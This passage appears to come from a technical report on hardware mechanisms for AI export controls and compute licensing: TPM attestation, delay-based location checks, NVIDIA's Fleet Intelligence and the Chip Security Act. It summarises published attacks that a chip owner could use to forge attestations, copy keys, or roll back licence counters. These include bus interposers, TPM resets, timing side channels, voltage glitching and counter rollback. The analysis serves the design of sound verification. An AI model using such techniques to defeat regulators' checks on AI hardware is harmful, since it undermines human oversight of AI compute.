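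A regulator could improve the tag by controlling it. An inspector would visit the data centre, write the place and date into the TPM, and set a policy so that only the regulator could change them. The signed tag would then be reliable evidence that an inspector had seen this TPM in that place on that day. With monthly visits, the evidence would be up to a month old. It would also cover only the TPM's location, and the GPUs might have left Malaysia without the TPM.

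Adding a satellite-positioning receiver would not help much. Reception is poor inside a data centre, and an owner who controls the building can feed the receiver a false signal.

### Measuring distance by delay

A verifier can get evidence of a chip's current location by measuring how quickly it answers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a trusted computer, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number and receives a correct answer after time t, the chip's distance d satisfies

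d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. An answer after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km.

Suppose an export licence allows a set of GPUs to be in Kuala Lumpur, where the regulator has a landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so an answer from a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. It would take longer in practice, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely follow a straight line. An answer within 5 milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen.

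The owner can make a chip appear farther from the landmark by delaying its answer, but can't make it appear nearer, because the answer can't arrive sooner than physics allows. Forwarding the question to a chip in another country only adds delay, so this check resists the relay that defeats an ordinary quote. However, an honest owner's chips may fail the check when the network is busy, and the regulator needs a landmark close to every large data centre.

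A TPM is poorly suited to answering such questions. Parno calculated that light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature. Signing takes about half a second, and the ordinary variation in that time would hide the 17 milliseconds that separate Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen. The regulator could not safely subtract the usual signing time either, because an owner who had copied the key to a faster computer would gain almost half a second, enough to answer from anywhere in the world.

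Distance-bounding protocols separate the timed step from the slow signature. The chip first commits to secret values, then answers the landmark's rapid challenges with very simple calculations, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. But with a TPM, another component would have to give the rapid answers. If that component were ordinary software, the owner could run it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and have the TPM in Shenzhen sign the record later.

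The same device therefore needs to hold the key and give the timed answers, and for export controls that device should be the AI chip. A GPU already has its own key and processors that can answer in well under a millisecond, but NVIDIA would have to supply the firmware. The check would then locate the GPU itself, unless its owner had extracted the key.

### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor GPUs across their data centres. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia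 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. NVIDIA sells millions of data-centre GPUs a year, so the software still does not cover most of them. NVIDIA said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there, which suggests that it does not see the software as a replacement for inspections.

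NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool existed but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A smuggler has no reason to run monitoring software on a smuggled chip. The new requirement could still help, because NVIDIA can compare the chips that report with the chips it sold and ask customers about any that are missing. The smuggler in CNAS's example would have had to explain why none of the 2,400 chips were reporting.

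### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Its sponsors said that the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account of NVIDIA's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the evidence is Foster's recollection. His account is at least technically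 plausible, since the GPUs already have keys and can sign reports.

The bill doesn't require cryptography. According to Newsroom America, companies could comply through facility inspections, attestations (here meaning a company's own declarations, not signed measurements), or pings, in which a GPU signals its location when it comes online. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Rehman reads this as letting the department choose the mechanism and requiring only one.

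Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, so nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits. A location tag that an inspector renews on a fixed date has the same weakness.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law. In November, the Senate was considering it and two other chip-security bills for the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress reliably passes each year. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal describes the AI Overwatch Act as the main one. It would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would probably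 increase the rewards for smuggling them.

If Congress passes the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could choose inspections and never require a chip to sign anything. If it chose pings instead, it would have little reason to involve the server's TPM, because the GPU can answer faster and is the part the law restricts.

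## What can an attacker do at the wires between the TPM and the computer?

A discrete TPM receives everything it records about a server over its bus, the exposed wires that connect it to the processor. Anyone who opens the case can read the messages on those wires, change them, or restart the TPM while the computer keeps running. Researchers have done all three with cheap equipment. These attacks let the server's owner copy secrets that the TPM releases, or get it to sign a false record of what software the server started. They don't break into the chip, so its keys and counters stay intact.

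*Analyzing trusted platform communication*, an early study by Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel, examined how a dishonest owner could attack the bus between the TPM and the computer. They recorded the bus traffic in an IBM desktop, and their first experiments suggested that the TPM did not detect interference on the wires.

### Reading secrets as they cross the bus

In BitLocker's default set-up, a discrete TPM sends the disk's master key to the processor unencrypted as Windows starts. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes reading that key from an HP laptop with a TPM 1.2 and from a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0. A circuit board costing about NZ$40 was enough. TPM 2.0 can encrypt its responses, but Windows did not use the feature.

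Microsoft replied that it knew about the problem, that the problem affected all discrete TPMs, and that worried customers should require a PIN or something similar at start-up. It also said the attack required skill and lengthy access to the machine. Fabio (2024), in *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds*, reports that a researcher known as stacksmashing tested the claim about lengthy access and got the key in 43 seconds, with less than $10 of hardware. The target was a ten-year-old Lenovo laptop with an unused connector that led straight to the bus, so this was close to the best case for an attacker.

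Reading the bus threatens any AI governance design in which the TPM releases a secret, such as the start-up key in the licence for 100 starts. Reading alone does not let the owner forge a report, because the signing key never leaves the TPM. The quotes that cross the bus are meant for outsiders anyway.

### Changing messages on the way

An attacker who can change messages can also corrupt the PCRs. Winter and Dietrich (2012), in *A Hijacker’s Guide to the LPC Bus*, noted that nobody had yet reported such an attack on the bus, then carried one out with simple, inexpensive equipment. The attack defeated the chain of trust that measured boot is supposed to provide.

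*TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) describes an interposer, a device that sits between the TPM and the processor and can alter the messages between them. Suppose an owner installs a modified boot loader. The firmware measures it correctly and sends the hash to the TPM, but the interposer substitutes the hash of the approved boot loader. In the earlier toy example, the firmware would send 46, the TPM would receive 45, and the register would end at the approved value of 30. The owner's software can edit the event log to match. The quote then passes every check, because its signature, nonce and certificate are all genuine.

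Boone put the cost at under $50 in the title of a talk, and estimated that a practised attacker could insert the device in seconds where the TPM is a plug-in module. The prototype worked only on I2C, a bus more common in small devices than in PCs, and Boone thought that faster buses might need faster hardware. OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, the abstract of a talk at a firmware conference, says that the TPMs on modern servers can be compromised with less than $30 of equipment, and that the attacks are getting easier as data-centre servers become more modular.

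Besides falsifying measurements, an interposer can replace the TPM's random numbers with ones the attacker knows, which could weaken other cryptography on the server. It can also send malformed responses that trigger bugs in the software that reads them. NCC Group, Boone's employer, found more than 30 such bugs in a short review, and Boone used one to crash the Linux kernel. An owner might use such a bug to take over a server after it has started the approved software and produced an accurate quote.

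### Restarting only the TPM

If the TPM restarts without the computer, its PCRs return to their starting values while the software they recorded keeps running. The owner can then send the TPM the hashes of an approved start-up, which are easy to find because event logs list them.

Kauer's 2007 paper *OSLO* describes attacks on systems, such as BitLocker, that rely on this start-up record. Kauer had discovered the reset problem in July 2004 in a TPM built to version 1.1 of the standard.

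Werling and colleagues reproduced the attack more than twenty years later on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with an ASRock motherboard. Both computers had Infineon TPM 2.0 chips and used BitLocker's default settings. The researchers started each computer with their own copy of Linux, restarted the TPM, and entered the record of a normal Windows start, and the TPM released the disk key. Each attack needed under ten minutes of physical access, and the parts cost at most $5.

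Werling and colleagues argue that resetting the TPM is easier than reading the bus, disputing the Trusted Computing Group's claim that reading typically takes less effort than interfering. Reading requires good contact with several fine wires and equipment costing from about $10 to $1,499, whereas a reset requires access to only one suitable connection. They acknowledge that some boards may tie the TPM's reset to the computer's, which would prevent this version of the attack.

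At ten minutes per machine, the attack is practical even in a large data centre. Ten technicians could attack 10,000 servers in roughly a month, or about 1,700 hours of total work, though they would have to repeat it whenever the servers restarted.

On some computers, an attacker can forge the TPM's PCRs without opening the case. dotat.at's *TPM GPIO fail* (2024) demonstrates a software-only attack that sets a discrete TPM's PCRs to arbitrary values, and attributes the flaw to the computer makers' firmware. In *A Bad Dream* (2018), Han, Shin and colleagues had already reset and forged PCRs by exploiting power management. One of the two flaws they used was in the TPM 2.0 specification itself, according to Werling and colleagues. An owner could run attacks like these on thousands of vulnerable servers at once.

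The reset count in a TPM 2.0 quote would reveal the extra restart, but the owner could plausibly blame a crash or repair.

The damage to a governance guarantee depends on the job the TPM does in it.

| Job of the TPM | Reading the bus | Changing messages or restarting the TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a start-up key to the server | The owner copies the key during a licensed start | The owner obtains the key with unapproved software |
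| Quoting the PCRs | No effect | The TPM signs a false record |
| Signing FLOP reports only when the PCRs are right | No effect | An unapproved program can have any total signed |
| Signing a limited number of licence answers for the accelerator | No effect | The limit still holds |

The last row covers the design where the accelerator requires a signed response from the TPM before each hour of work. The TPM counts every response, whichever program requests it, and a restart does not lower the count. An owner could use a false start-up record to run unapproved software, but not for more hours than the licence allows.

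### Late launch

Kauer proposed late launch, the method Flicker uses, as a remedy because an attacker who only restarts the TPM cannot reproduce the approved value of PCR 17.

The TPM recognises a late launch by a label on the command showing which part of the computer sent it, but the label travels over the same bus. Kursawe and colleagues warned that an attacker who could copy such labels could give any command special privileges, and Boone found that the labels offered very little defence against an interposer. Late launch therefore forces the owner to use an interposer instead of a simple reset. Interposers are available for less than $50, so this adds little to the cost of the attack.

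### Encrypting and authenticating the messages

Software can open a protected session with a TPM 2.0 chip, in which both sides derive a shared key. Used properly, the key lets them encrypt the sensitive parts of their messages so that an eavesdropper can't read them, and add a code that reveals any change to a message.

Boone found that these protections were often missing in practice. The standard made sessions optional for many commands, including the one that extends a PCR, and developers generally left them out wherever they could. In some operations, a start-up program called tboot added codes to its own messages but never checked the ones on the TPM's replies. An interposer could also substitute its own public key for the TPM's and so become the other party to the session. Checking the endorsement certificate would reveal the substitution, but Boone found no driver that did this before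 starting the session.

The Linux kernel now authenticates its TPM commands and encrypts random numbers and the keys it seals or unseals, according to the kernel documentation's *TPM Security*. It bases each session on a value that the TPM replaces whenever it restarts. If somebody restarts the TPM without restarting the computer, sessions based on the old value fail, so the kernel can tell that something is wrong. An interposer could still substitute its own key at the beginning, so another program has to use the endorsement certificate later to check the key the kernel used.

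All of this assumes a trustworthy kernel. Werling and colleagues ran their own kernel, which could simply omit the checks. After restarting the TPM, an attacker can open a new session with it that is validly encrypted and authenticated. The encryption protects the secret from eavesdroppers, but the TPM is sending it to the attacker's own software, which has the key to decrypt it. Kursawe and colleagues had already noted that an encrypted channel to TPM 1.2 would not stop an attacker from faking a restart.

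Werling and colleagues also considered hiding the PCR values and event log so that an attacker would not know what to enter. They concluded that this would only slow an attacker down, and verifiers need the log to interpret a quote. Hiding them would help a regulator even less, because an owner who starts the approved software once can work out its measurements.

### Why a PIN doesn't help a regulator

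If BitLocker is set to require a PIN, the TPM does not release the disk key until somebody enters it. Microsoft, Pulse Security, and Werling and colleagues all recommend this setting. A thief can still open the laptop, connect to the bus and forge the PCRs, but cannot read the key from the bus without the PIN.

In AI governance, the person entering the PIN would normally be the owner, who is also the attacker. A regulator could keep the PIN secret and send it to the server at each start, but the owner controls the software that receives it and would learn it the first time it was sent. A password on the firmware settings might stop a thief from starting another operating system, but it fails against the owner for the same reason.

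The protection that physical security offers also depends on whether the guards work for the attacker. In *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, a discussion among Linux developers, Sakkinen (2018) doubted that interposers deserved priority, arguing that opening a laptop would leave marks and that an attempt in a data centre with armed guards would probably fail. That is reasonable if the attacker is an intruder. If the attacker is the company that owns the data centre, the guards would keep inspectors out while letting the company's technicians tamper with the hardware.

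### The Trusted Computing Group's guidance

The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) describes how to protect a sealed secret from an attacker who moves the TPM to another computer. The original computer holds a second secret that only trusted software, such as its firmware, can read. Each time the computer starts, the firmware uses this second secret to fill a slot in the TPM's memory over an encrypted session. The TPM releases the sealed secret only if the slot holds the right value.

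Werling and colleagues write that the group's guidance does not address combining a reset with a false record. This criticism seems too harsh for sealed secrets, because restarting the TPM also clears the slot, and an attacker's operating system could not refill it without the computer's secret. It is fairer for remote attestation, because the design does nothing to protect an ordinary quote of the PCRs. The design also depends on trustworthy firmware, and a determined owner may be able to replace the firmware or exploit a bug in it.

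In May 2026, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) addressed both problems in a draft for public comment. The draft assumes that the attacker can control the bus and supply the server's firmware, and it lists a "spurious TPM reset" among the attacks to counter. Its solution needs a small security component inside the main processor's package:

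1. The component measures the firmware and derives a key that depends on the result. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key.
2. The firmware records the TPM's identity in the component and opens an authenticated session with the TPM.
3. The firmware uses its key to create a checkpoint in the TPM's memory, and then gives up access to that key until the next restart.
4. If somebody restarts the TPM alone, the checkpoint disappears, and the software now running has no key with which to recreate it.
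5. A remote verifier checks the firmware's measurements, the checkpoint, and whether this TPM belongs with this processor.

Recording the TPM's identity stops a variant of the attack in which the attacker connects a second TPM for part of the start-up. The second TPM receives the true measurements, while the attacker feeds false ones to the real TPM.

This would help a regulator much more than a PIN or an ordinary session, because the secret at the processor's end of the bus belongs to a component that the owner does not control. The verifier traces the component's certificate back to the processor's manufacturer. But the draft carries a warning not to design products from it yet, and it does not cover attacks that open the chips, steal their root secrets or exploit unknown software bugs. It does not cover denial of service either, so a regulator would still need to penalise missing reports.

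The draft's preferred option is to keep the measurements in the processor's component instead of sending them to the TPM. The TPM would still be useful for functions the component may lack, but it would no longer be the main source of evidence about what the server had started.

Computer makers are developing defences too. In March 2026, HP announced TPM Guard for business laptops, which encrypts the link between the processor and the TPM and makes the TPM unusable if anyone removes it (HP, 2026). HP says the attacks TPM Guard prevents take under a minute with $20 of hardware, and it has proposed the technology to the Trusted Computing Group as an industry standard. The claims about both the threat and the protection come from HP, which sells the product. A regulator could rely on this kind of protection for AI servers only if server makers adopted it and outsiders tested it against resets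 as well as eavesdropping.

### Moving the TPM inside the processor

Boone recommended making a discrete TPM harder to reach by soldering it to the board instead of using a plug-in module, covering it with a shield and resin, and running the wires through the board's inner layers. These measures make an attack more difficult, but Boone thought the most resilient solution was to put the TPM in the same package as the main processor, which leaves no exposed bus.

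Werling and colleagues also argue that firmware TPMs, and any others inside the processor, are more secure than discrete chips, which reverses the Trusted Computing Group's ranking. Firmware TPMs have weaknesses too, as *faulTPM* (2023) showed for AMD's version, but Werling and colleagues consider the practical attack surface of firmware TPMs fundamentally smaller than that of discrete chips.

The argument for discrete chips is that they have certified tamper resistance. Main processors are much larger and more complicated, and most of their circuitry is unrelated to security. Kursawe and colleagues raised this problem when manufacturers first built TPMs into other chips on the main board. They expected integrated TPMs to be harder to certify and perhaps harder to protect against attacks on the chip. They also suspected that an attacker might still restart the whole combined chip without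 restarting the computer, but they had not tried it.

The two sides are largely talking about different attacks. A discrete chip's tamper resistance helps against an attacker trying to extract its keys, but not against one who forges a start-up record from outside the chip. Since forging the record takes minutes and costs almost nothing, a regulator choosing between ordinary servers should probably prefer an integrated TPM for attestation. The choice is less clear for a TPM used mainly to guard a long-lived key or a counter, because bus attacks leave those intact. The choice would also change if servers adopted the 2026 guidance, because a regulator could then have both a discrete chip's tamper resistance and a protected bus.

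Integrating the TPM into the main processor removes only the wires between those two. A start-up key would still have to travel to the accelerator over a connection that the owner can tap, so an accelerator that checks signed answers from the TPM remains the safer design.

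## How well do a TPM's own keys and counters withstand physical attack?

Bus attacks leave a TPM's keys and counters intact, so an owner who wants to copy a key or lower a counter has to attack the TPM itself. Researchers have recovered signing keys from discrete TPMs, usually by exploiting flaws in the chip's calculations, without opening it. They have also used less than $200 of equipment to extract everything an AMD firmware TPM stores. The most worrying result for licensing came in November 2026, when a team at the Technical University of Berlin reset firmware TPMs' counters to earlier values by restoring old copies of the TPMs' records.

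### Opening a discrete chip

In February 2010, the hardware security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky told the Black Hat conference that he had opened an Infineon TPM and read data from its internal wiring. The work took him about six months. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible, but that few users were at risk because the attacks required so much skill.

A company with a billion-dollar data centre could hire a specialist to do this, so the difficulty of the attack is less reassuring here than it may be for a laptop owner. Much of the six months presumably went on learning how the chip worked, so attacking a second chip of the same design would take less time. But each TPM holds different keys, so the company would have to open one for every server it wanted to impersonate, and might destroy some of them.

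Few researchers seem to have followed Tarnovsky's example. The abstract for *Practical PCR forgery* (Open Source Firmware Conference, 2024) calls direct extraction of a discrete TPM's root keys "rather difficult" and turns to attacks from outside the chip. In 2023, *faulTPM* reported no known attack that had exposed a discrete TPM's whole state. This is only modest evidence that the chips are strong, because the bus was a much easier target for researchers.

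### Keys that leaked from closed chips

An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Infineon's software library generated primes of a special form to save time. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues showed that this form let anyone calculate the private key from the public key. They estimated that their attack, known as ROCA, would take about 140 processor-years and cost $20,000 to $40,000 to break a 2,048-bit key, a common size in TPMs.

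The attacker never has to touch the TPM, and the work divides easily among many processors. An AI company with 10,000 servers of 100 processor cores each could finish the work in just over an hour. Infineon's firmware update fixed key generation in its TPMs, but owners still had to replace their existing weak keys.

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, recovered keys by timing signatures. An elliptic-curve signature has two parts, r and s. To make one, the TPM chooses a new secret number k and calculates

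s = k⁻¹(H(m) + d·r) mod n

Here d is the private key, H(m) is the hash of the message, and n is a public constant. Everything except k and d is public, so anyone who learns k can find the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − H(m)) mod n

The vulnerable TPMs signed slightly faster when the random number k began with zeros, so each fast signature revealed a few bits of its k. A known mathematical method can combine many such clues to recover the private key. For example, about one in 16 random numbers begins with four zero bits, so 1,300 signatures would include about 81 with such a k. Together, these would reveal some 325 bits, more than the 256 bits in the private key.

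Moghimi and colleagues recovered a signing key from Intel's firmware TPM in less than two minutes by timing about 1,300 signatures. They needed fewer than 40,000 signatures to recover one from a discrete STMicroelectronics TPM. They also recovered a server's key over a local network by timing 45,000 connections. Intel released a firmware update nine months after they reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics gave them an updated TPM, which withstood the attack.

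The owner of an AI server can request as many signatures as it likes from its own TPM. At two a second, 40,000 signatures would take under six hours, and the owner could collect them from all its servers at once without opening any of the machines.

A third flaw did require physical access. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers elliptic-curve keys by measuring radio emissions while the chip signs data. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, and listed TPMs among the Infineon products that used the same faulty library. The equipment cost about €11,000. Infineon wrote a corrected library, but owners of existing YubiKeys could not install it.

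### Extracting a firmware TPM's whole state

AMD's firmware TPM runs on a small security processor inside the main processor. It encrypts its keys and other records and stores them on the flash chip that holds the computer's firmware. The encryption keys are derived from a secret unique to each processor.

*faulTPM* obtained that secret through voltage glitching, in which a brief, well-timed drop in a chip's supply voltage causes an error. The error let the researchers run their own program on the security processor to get what they needed to calculate the encryption keys. They could then read or change everything the TPM had stored.

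A TPM's policies no longer protect a key once an attacker has decrypted it. The TPM enforces conditions on PCRs, PINs and signatures when software requests the use of a key, but the attacker can now use the key without the TPM.

The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes. The attack worked on three computers with AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 consumer processors. With practice, the team could attack an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours. Once they had a processor's secret, they could decrypt the TPM's latest records in about 15 minutes.

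AMD cannot repair processors it has already sold, because the weakness is in the hardware and in permanent code. Replacing the TPM's keys doesn't help, because the owner can decrypt the new ones with the same secret. The tests did not include servers, but the glitching method came from earlier work on AMD's EPYC server processors.

Attacking 10,000 servers at two to three hours each would take 20,000 to 30,000 hours, or about 10 to 15 years of one person's working time. A large AI company could afford that labor, and each attack would probably take less time on identical servers than on unfamiliar ones. If the company attacked the servers before a regulator sealed them in enclosures, it would already have each processor's secret, and on some machines it could then use software to copy the encrypted records from the flash chip. A regulator relying on these TPMs would therefore need to seal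 the servers before their owner received them.

*faulTPM* recommends discrete TPMs for keys that should never leave the TPM.

### Certificates for false keys

In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws that two Intel researchers had found in its TPM 2.0 reference code, which manufacturers can adapt for their own products. The flaws let an attacker forge attestations without opening the computer.

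The first flaw undermines credential activation, the test that links an attestation key to a genuine TPM. The test depends on the TPM using the name of the key it has loaded. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), the code could reuse a memory slot without first erasing it, so the TPM might use the name of a different key. An owner could exploit this to obtain a certificate for a key held in ordinary software, and then use that key to sign false quotes.

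The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes the second flaw, a timing leak in RSA decryption. An attacker can use it to decrypt messages meant for the endorsement key. Credential activation relies on only the TPM being able to decrypt those messages, so this flaw also lets an attacker obtain certificates for false keys.

An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's commands to exploit the flaws in the TPM 2.0 reference code, according to *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws. A server's owner already has that access. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* rates the severity of the flaws at 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10 and lists dozens of processor families with affected firmware TPMs, including the EPYC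 4004 and 4005 server series. AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May, before the public disclosure.

AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes an earlier flaw in the reference code that ordinary applications could exploit, perhaps to read data stored in the TPM. Shared code can give several manufacturers' TPMs the same weakness. A regulator might require signatures from three manufacturers' TPMs to guard against a back door in one of them, but this would give much less protection if all three manufacturers had started from the same faulty code.

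### Restoring a firmware TPM's old records

A discrete TPM keeps its counters in its own memory. The firmware TPMs from AMD and Intel, and Microsoft's Pluton when it acts as a TPM, save theirs on the computer's flash chip. Encryption prevents the owner from reading or editing these records, but the owner can still copy them and write the old copy back later, which is called a rollback attack. If the processor doesn't detect the swap, the TPM resumes from the old records, including the old counter values.

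Many newer computers try to detect rollbacks with a replay-protected monotonic counter (RPMC), which is a counter inside the flash chip. In outline, it works like this:

1. During manufacture, the processor and the flash chip receive a shared secret key.
2. Each time the computer starts, they use this key to derive a temporary one.
3. When the TPM's records change, the processor tells the flash chip to raise its counter. The encrypted records contain a matching count.
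4. To read the counter, the processor sends a random number. The flash chip returns it with the count and a code made with the temporary key, which shows that the answer is authentic and recent.
5. If the count doesn't match the records, the processor rejects them and starts the TPM afresh, without its old keys.

In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested nine laptops and desktops, four with an RPMC and five without. They first wrote old records back to the flash chip, which seven of the computers detected. The other two, both AMD desktops without an RPMC, accepted the old records, and their TPMs' counts of wrong PINs returned to the earlier values.

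The team then found two ways around the RPMC. AMD's firmware sends the flash chip an instruction to raise the counter but doesn't check that it has gone up. A small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip can block the instruction and report success. The counter stays where it was, and the old records still match it.

The other method exploits flash chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market. A voltage glitch can make the chip reveal its temporary key, which takes about a second with the best settings. On Intel computers, the processor sends the flash chip the same input at every start, so the key never changes. After one successful glitch, the circuit board can forge the counter's responses indefinitely.

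| Computer | Result of restoring old records | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AMD without an RPMC | Worked on both desktops tested, with only a device for rewriting flash chips | A new form of rollback protection |
| AMD with an RPMC | Worked with a board that blocks counter updates | AMD firmware that checks each update |
| Intel with a Winbond RPMC | Worked with a leaked key and a board that forges answers | A redesigned flash chip, or a return to Intel's older protection |
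| Intel without an RPMC | Failed on all three computers tested | None needed for this attack |

Intel's older protection apparently uses a counter that does not depend on the flash chip. The newer design is weaker because it puts an important part of the firmware TPM's security back on an exposed bus.

Werling and colleagues also found that the RPMCs from all three flash manufacturers they tested return to zero after 4,294,967,295. Counting that far took four weeks on a Winbond chip and six weeks on chips from Macronix and GigaDevice. The team considers the effect on TPMs minor. Macronix calculated that a counter would take about 680 years to overflow at the fastest normal update rate, and declined to treat overflow as a practical threat.

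### From 19 years to 20 days

Werling and colleagues demonstrated the attacks by guessing PINs. Windows normally sets the TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 19 years. They got 32 more guesses at each restart by restoring the old records.

Researchers attacked BitLocker on an Intel-based Framework laptop, whose Winbond flash chip leaked its key. Their automated set-up tried 236 PINs in 6 minutes and 55 seconds, and the last one unlocked the disk. They had chosen the PIN themselves and started the search close to it, so they calculated the worst-case time from the measured speed.

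| PIN | Worst case with the documented lockout | Worst case with restored records |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits, Windows Hello | 69 days | 40 hours |
| Six digits, BitLocker | 19 years | 20 days |
| Eight digits, BitLocker | 1,903 years | 6 years |

Windows Hello, which unlocks Windows after it has started, took longer to attack because it requires a restart after every five guesses. The team ran this attack on an HP laptop with an AMD processor, using the board that blocks counter updates.

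The main component of the circuit board costs about $5. The attack still required considerable skill, because the team had to remove each laptop's flash chip and connect the board in its place. The team has published its designs and software, which should make the attack easier to repeat. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) adds that the team had to slow down the laptops' connections to their flash chips, because the board could not keep up at full speed.

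AMD confirmed the firmware flaw on 17 November and plans fixes for most of the affected processors by February 2027. Winbond was considering a new version of its chip but had not promised one. Microsoft decided to raise its recommended minimum for Windows Hello PINs from four digits to six.

AMD's update could help a regulator only if the owner installs it, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to. The regulator would therefore need to refuse reports from TPMs with old firmware. Werling and colleagues add that the processor must also block a return to older firmware, or an attacker could reinstall the flawed version.

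### What a rollback would do to a licence

Restoring a firmware TPM's old records should lower a licence counter as well as the count of wrong PINs, because the TPM saves both in the same records. This is an inference, since Werling and colleagues tested PIN lockouts and did not test AI licences.

The licence lets a TPM sign 100 answers, each allowing an accelerator to run for an hour. The owner could copy the TPM's records when the count is zero, use all 100 answers, and then restart the server with the old copy. The TPM would then be ready to sign another 100. In the BitLocker test, each restart and restoration took about a minute. A server might take ten minutes, but the owner would do this only once every 100 hours, so it would lose less than 0.2% of its computing time.

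Most of the other records that might expose the owner would also revert to earlier values. The TPM's saved data includes its restart count and the time on its clock, which the owner is allowed to set forward again.

Frequent signed readings of the counter would make cheating harder. If the regulator saw a count of 60 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, it would know something was wrong. But the owner could copy the records just after each reading and restore only the latest copy. With monthly readings, the owner could reuse the remaining allowance many times in a month and still show a plausible count at the end.

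A rollback could also undo a joint decision. If several governments vote to tighten the rule stored in a TPM, the owner could restore the records from before the vote. To prevent this, the governments would have to design their licences so that the accelerator rejects answers given under the old rule.

The accelerator could protect itself by storing the highest count it has received, but then it would need its own secure memory, which the TPM was supposed to provide. For a licence counter, a discrete TPM is therefore better than the firmware TPMs that failed these tests. An owner would have to get inside the discrete chip or find a flaw in its software to lower the count.

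### What a stolen endorsement key is worth

An owner with a stolen endorsement key needs only a program to fake a server, whereas a cuckoo attack requires a working stand-in server, with its own TPM, for each server the owner wants to fake.

The program can pass credential activation, obtain a certificate for an attestation key, and sign a quote with any PCR values, restart count or counter reading the owner chooses. It can run on any computer. The owner could use one stolen key for a thousand servers, sell copies to other companies, or give them to a foreign government. If a regulator accepted any genuine TPM, one key stolen from the weakest model would defeat the whole system.

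Direct anonymous attestation would make copies of the secret key it uses harder to notice, unless the verifier used labels to link signatures from the same key. A register of endorsement keys limits the damage from stolen keys, because the owner would have to steal 1,000 keys to fake 1,000 servers. At the two to three hours per key in *faulTPM*, that would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Opening 1,000 discrete chips would probably take far longer.

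Stealing an attestation key, as TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK could allow, does less lasting harm. The owner can forge quotes under that key's certificate, but the regulator can require a new key once the maker has fixed the flaw. The endorsement key is harder to replace because it is the only key the TPM's maker has certified.

### How far revocation helps

A certificate's issuer can revoke it by adding it to a public list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. A regulator with its own register could remove the stolen key without waiting for the TPM's maker to act.

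However, a key can't be revoked until somebody discovers the theft. A company that reports a stolen laptop wants the key revoked, but an AI company that has extracted a key from its own server won't report it. The regulator might notice the same key being used in two places, or a counter reading that has fallen. A careful owner could avoid both signs by running only one copy of the key and keeping its records consistent.

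Direct anonymous attestation has its own form of revocation, in which verifiers reject signatures made with a known stolen secret. Verifiers must first obtain the secret, so this works if a thief publishes it but not if the owner keeps it private.

Revocation also leaves the regulator unsure which earlier reports to believe. Someone with the key can put any date in a report, and the TPM doesn't track calendar dates, so it can't be used to check them. The regulator might have to disregard every report made since an inspector last examined the server or another source last confirmed its records.

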